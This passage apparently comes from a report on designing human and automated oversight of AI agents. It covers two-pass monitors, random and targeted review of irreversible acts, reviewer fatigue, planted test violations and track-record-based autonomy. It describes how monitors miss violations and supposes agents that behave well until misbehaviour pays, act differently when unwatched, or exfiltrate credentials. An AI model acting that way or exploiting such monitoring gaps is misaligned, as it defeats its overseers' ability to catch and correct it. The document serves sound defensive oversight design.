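Designers can get some of the benefits of monitoring both with and without the agent's history by having the monitor judge each act twice. In the first pass, the monitor sees the proposed act, the task and the user's permissions, but not the agent's earlier conduct, and records a verdict and a confidence level. In the second pass, it also sees the history and may change the verdict, but it has to record the change and the reason.

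This design is modeled on linear sequential unmasking, a procedure that *Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson, Meissner and colleagues, 2015) proposed for forensic science. An examiner who has already seen a suspect's fingerprint may start to see its features in a blurred print from the crime scene. The procedure therefore has the examiner analyze the crime-scene print and record a level of confidence in each judgment before seeing the suspect's print.

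An earlier version of the procedure let examiners change their analysis freely afterwards, as long as they documented the changes. Dror and colleagues wanted to restrict this, because documentation makes a biased change visible but doesn't prevent it. They suggested limiting the number of changes, or letting examiners add to their analysis but not delete from it. If an examiner wants to reverse a confident judgment, a second examiner could review the evidence without knowing the context.

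Experiments give these concerns some support. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early study in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments of the same prints after researchers told them that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory put more emphasis on a linear approach partly because circular reasoning had contributed to its false identification of a man named Mayfield.

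Critics of such procedures argue that context makes examiners more accurate. However, *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes an analysis by Thompson in which irrelevant information that lowers an examiner's threshold can greatly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person. The critics' argument is stronger for AI agents, because an agent's earlier steps are often relevant to its current one. This is a reason to reveal the history in a second pass instead of hiding it altogether.

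The worry with a good record is that it will make the monitor too slow to flag a violation, whereas the usual worry in forensic work is that context will make an examiner too ready to find a match. The rules for changing a verdict should therefore make a flag harder to withdraw than to add. After reading the history, the monitor could freely change a "safe" verdict to a flag, but to withdraw a flag it would have to cite something specific, such as the message in which the user authorized that outside address. Saying that the agent had been careful all morning wouldn't be enough. The user's approval of a similar action wouldn't be enough either, and Claude Code's monitor missed some violations because it relied on such approval.

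Suppose the first pass catches 80% of violations and flags 10% of harmless acts, or about 100 in an episode of 1,000 calls. If the second pass withdraws 90% of the false alarms but also 10% of the correct flags, the catch rate falls to 72% and about 10 false alarms remain. Any newly missed violations would be in the log of withdrawn flags. The company could have a person check a sample of those flags, starting with the ones the monitor had been most confident about.

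Two passes take more time and computing than one, and the first, like any stateless monitor, misses harm spread over steps that each look harmless. The second would miss it too if it looked only at flagged acts, so the monitor should also read the ledger at regular intervals and before any irreversible act. When people do the judging, the first pass needs someone who hasn't been watching the agent, because an engineer who has watched it all morning can't forget its record.

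No published study appears to have tested this two-pass design on AI agents. The experiment with agents A, B and C would do so, because a monitor that withdrew more flags under A's name than under C's would be giving credit for the good record.

### Random checks and irreversible acts

Even with a good monitor, people should review some of an agent's work themselves. The simplest safeguard is to check at least a fixed share of all steps, such as 5%, however good the agent's record becomes. Software should choose the steps at random, because a reviewer who trusts the agent may choose easy ones or skip the checks. Similarly, in aviation security, national regulations can require hand searches of a set percentage of bags, as Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) mention in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*.

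Random checks also keep the record informative, because they show how the agent behaves on steps that nobody had a reason to examine. But most of the time spent on them goes to reviewing harmless work, and they are unlikely to catch a violation that happens only once.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps, 20 of which are irreversible, such as deleting a database or sending data outside the company. Reviewers have time to check 50 steps and notice 80% of the violations in the steps they check. If they choose the 50 steps at random, the chance of catching any one violation is 50/1,000 × 0.8, or 4%. If they check all 20 irreversible steps and a random 30 of the other 980, they catch 80% of irreversible violations and 30/980 × 0.8, or about 2.4%, of the rest.

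| Use of the 50 reviews | Chance of catching an irreversible violation | Chance of catching any other violation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 steps at random | 4% | 4% |
| All 20 irreversible steps and 30 others | 80% | 2.4% |
| Two reviewers for each irreversible step, and 10 other steps | 96% | 0.8% |

The last row assumes that the two reviewers make independent mistakes. Reviewers who share the same training and see the same uninformative prompt would probably miss many of the same violations, so the real figure would be lower.

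Reviewing the irreversible steps can prevent more harm than random selection, even if it doesn't catch more violations. If a violation is equally likely at every step, the first two plans both catch 4% of violations, because each covers 50 of the 1,000 steps. The third covers only 30 different steps and catches about 2.7%. The first two plans catch different violations, however. If an irreversible violation does 100 times as much harm as any other, random selection prevents 4% of the expected harm, while the second plan prevents about 55%. The second plan's advantage is even greater against an agent that behaves well until it has a valuable opportunity, if that opportunity involves an irreversible act.

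The review must happen before the act, so the agent has to wait for a person, perhaps overnight. The company also has to know which acts are irreversible. If its list omits 5 of the 20, and the reviewers spread the time this saves over the remaining steps, they catch only about 61% of irreversible violations. A list based on command names is especially likely to leave gaps. Anthropic instructs its monitor to consider what a command would do, and to treat several linked commands as one action.

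Overseers may also disagree about what is risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, a language model labeled 125 agent actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 safe, but the cautious one only 45. Human reviewers might differ by more or less than this, but a company can't assume that its engineers all agree on which actions are safe.

The 30 random reviews are a partial safeguard against such gaps. They are weak within one episode, but over 100 episodes reviewers would check 3,000 ordinary steps. If they found no violations, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 0.13% on the violation rate for those steps, after allowing for the 20% of violations that reviewers miss.

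### When more reviews make oversight worse

The example assumes that reviewers notice 80% of violations however many steps they have already read. *Oversight Has a Capacity* explores what could happen if they get tired. It is a model and not a human study. An automated guard scores each of the 125 actions for risk, allows those below a threshold and sends the rest to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action on review number n is

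r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before they tire. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. Their catch rate then falls to 50% by the 50th review and 20% by the 65th, where it stays.

If the guard sends too few actions to the reviewer, it allows dangerous ones itself. If it sends too many, the reviewer is tired by the time some of the dangerous ones arrive. The safest choice in the simulation lies between these extremes:

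| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the simulation, sending more work to a reviewer who gets tired can reduce safety, but that result depends on the assumed rate of tiring, and nobody has fitted the formula to real reviewers. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect and never recovers, whereas real people can take breaks and make mistakes when fresh. Anthropic's testers, for example, missed most dangerous commands even early in their sessions.

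The best shares of actions to send to a person, 64% to 72%, also don't apply to ordinary work. About two-thirds of the actions in the simulation were dangerous, because the paper deliberately used a difficult set. If only one action in 1,000 were dangerous, a guard that sent 64% of all actions to a person would waste nearly all of that person's attention. The best share would probably be much smaller, but finding it would require data on how quickly real reviewers tire and how well the guard picks out dangerous actions.

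Employing more people is one way to handle more reviews. If each reviewer could do 25 reviews without tiring, two could do the 50 in the earlier example. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss center for security research, describes a study of airport screeners under a high workload. The share of prohibited items they detected began to fall after ten minutes and fell faster as the shift went on. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners usually moved to a different post about every 20 minutes.

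Fresh reviewers cost more and need time to learn what the agent is doing. They may also adopt their predecessor's trust in the agent if the handover note reads "no problems so far". A note that lists the agent's permissions and open questions would give them context without the predecessor's verdict. If the reviewer is a language model, running each check in a new conversation keeps its earlier verdicts from influencing later ones.

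### Planted test violations

Real violations are so rare that a company can't tell from them whether its reviewers are still paying attention. Airports have the same problem with guns and bombs. Many use threat image projection, which adds stored X-ray images of prohibited items to images of passengers' bags. According to Buser and colleagues, the usual share is 1% to 4% of bags. When screeners report a suspicious item, they immediately learn whether it was planted. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who detect too few of the planted items.

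Buser and colleagues analyzed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They also had results from nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners' scores on the planted images predicted their performance in the covert tests, which is good evidence that planted items measure vigilance. This study alone doesn't show that planted items improve vigilance, but the screening experiment in which a run of frequent threats raised later detection suggests that they can.

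A few tests say little about one person. About 100 planted images per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and 30% was chance. That held only when the images were hard enough for screeners to miss more than 10% of them. A reliability of 0.7 is adequate for a first indication, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when the score has consequences for the individual. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability grows when a test becomes k times as long:

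new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If a 100-image test has a reliability of 0.7, reaching 0.8 takes about 170 images and reaching 0.9 takes about 390. An engineer who reviews 50 steps per episode, 3% of them planted as tests, would need about 67 episodes to complete even 100 tests. Companies could get an earlier answer for a whole team by pooling its results. They can run thousands of tests on a language-model monitor in a day.

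The tests also have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images from their own airport. The screeners judged that 34% contained visible artifacts or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of the images in which the system projected the item onto loose objects in a tray, and 8% of those in which it used a bag. Screeners could learn to spot such images without getting better at finding real threats.

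Planted violations in an agent's transcript could have the same weakness, since a command unrelated to the task is easy to notice for that reason alone. A better test would change one detail of a real step, such as the destination of an upload the agent was about to make. The software must never run the altered command, even if the reviewer approves it.

The kind of projection in this study records only hits and misses, so screeners could improve their scores by reporting more bags. A company should therefore also plant harmless acts that look suspicious and count how many its reviewers flag. It also has to prevent reviewers from dismissing a real violation as a test, so they should flag real and planted violations in the same way and learn only afterwards which kind they flagged.

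### Autonomy on a track record

There is a reasonable case for reviewing an agent less often when it has a good record. In the example, 980 of the 1,000 steps are reversible, and reviewing them all would delay the work and use up attention that people need for the other 20. A good record is evidence of how often an agent makes ordinary mistakes, and employers rely on similar evidence when they give staff more authority after a trial period. If a company never relaxes its checks, its engineers may also turn them off, as many Claude Code users have done.

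The main objection is that a record reveals little about a patient agent, which behaves well until misbehavior is worth more. An agent might also behave differently once it knows people have stopped reading its work. Better statistics on past conduct can't fully resolve either problem, so the company also has to limit how much harm the agent could do if its record is misleading.

One such limit is to grant autonomy separately for each kind of act. Suppose the company has properly checked 5,000 of an agent's file edits and 30 of its network requests, and found no violations. By the rule of three, the violation rate is at most about 0.06% for edits and 10% for network requests. If a bad edit costs $200 to repair, the expected damage from 1,000 unreviewed edits is at most about $120. If a leak costs $10,000, the expected damage from 1,000 unreviewed network requests is up to $1 million. On this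 record, the company could leave some file edits unreviewed while it continues to review every network request.

The $120 figure applies only to accidents, because a patient agent could choose the most damaging edit. Limiting the worst case protects the company whatever the agent's motives. The company could keep backups that the agent can't reach, cap the total data the agent can export, and continue to require approval for irreversible acts. With these limits, the agent in the example would have to stop for human approval 20 times instead of 1,000.

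The permissions should also be narrow. When a user turns on auto mode, Anthropic suspends earlier permissions that are known to let the agent run arbitrary code, but keeps specific ones, such as permission to run a code formatter. Someone who granted broad access while approving each action by hand may not have meant it to apply once they stopped watching. For similar reasons, a company should review an agent's permissions when it gets a new model version, new tools or a different kind of task.

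Random checks should continue after the company grants the agent autonomy, and the agent shouldn't know which steps people will read. The checks then provide evidence of how it behaves when it can't be sure of a review, which the earlier record lacked.

The company also needs a rule for taking autonomy away. When Claude Code's monitor blocks an action, it tells the agent to find a safer approach. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and hands the decision to a person, or ends the session if nobody is available. A company that withdrew all permissions after any mistake would soon be reviewing everything again, because an agent that makes a harmless mistake in 0.06% of its edits will make one about every 1,700 edits. The response should depend on what the agent did and why. A misspelled file name might justify a few extra checks on edits, but an attempt to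 send credentials to an unknown address should end the agent's autonomy until someone has found the cause.
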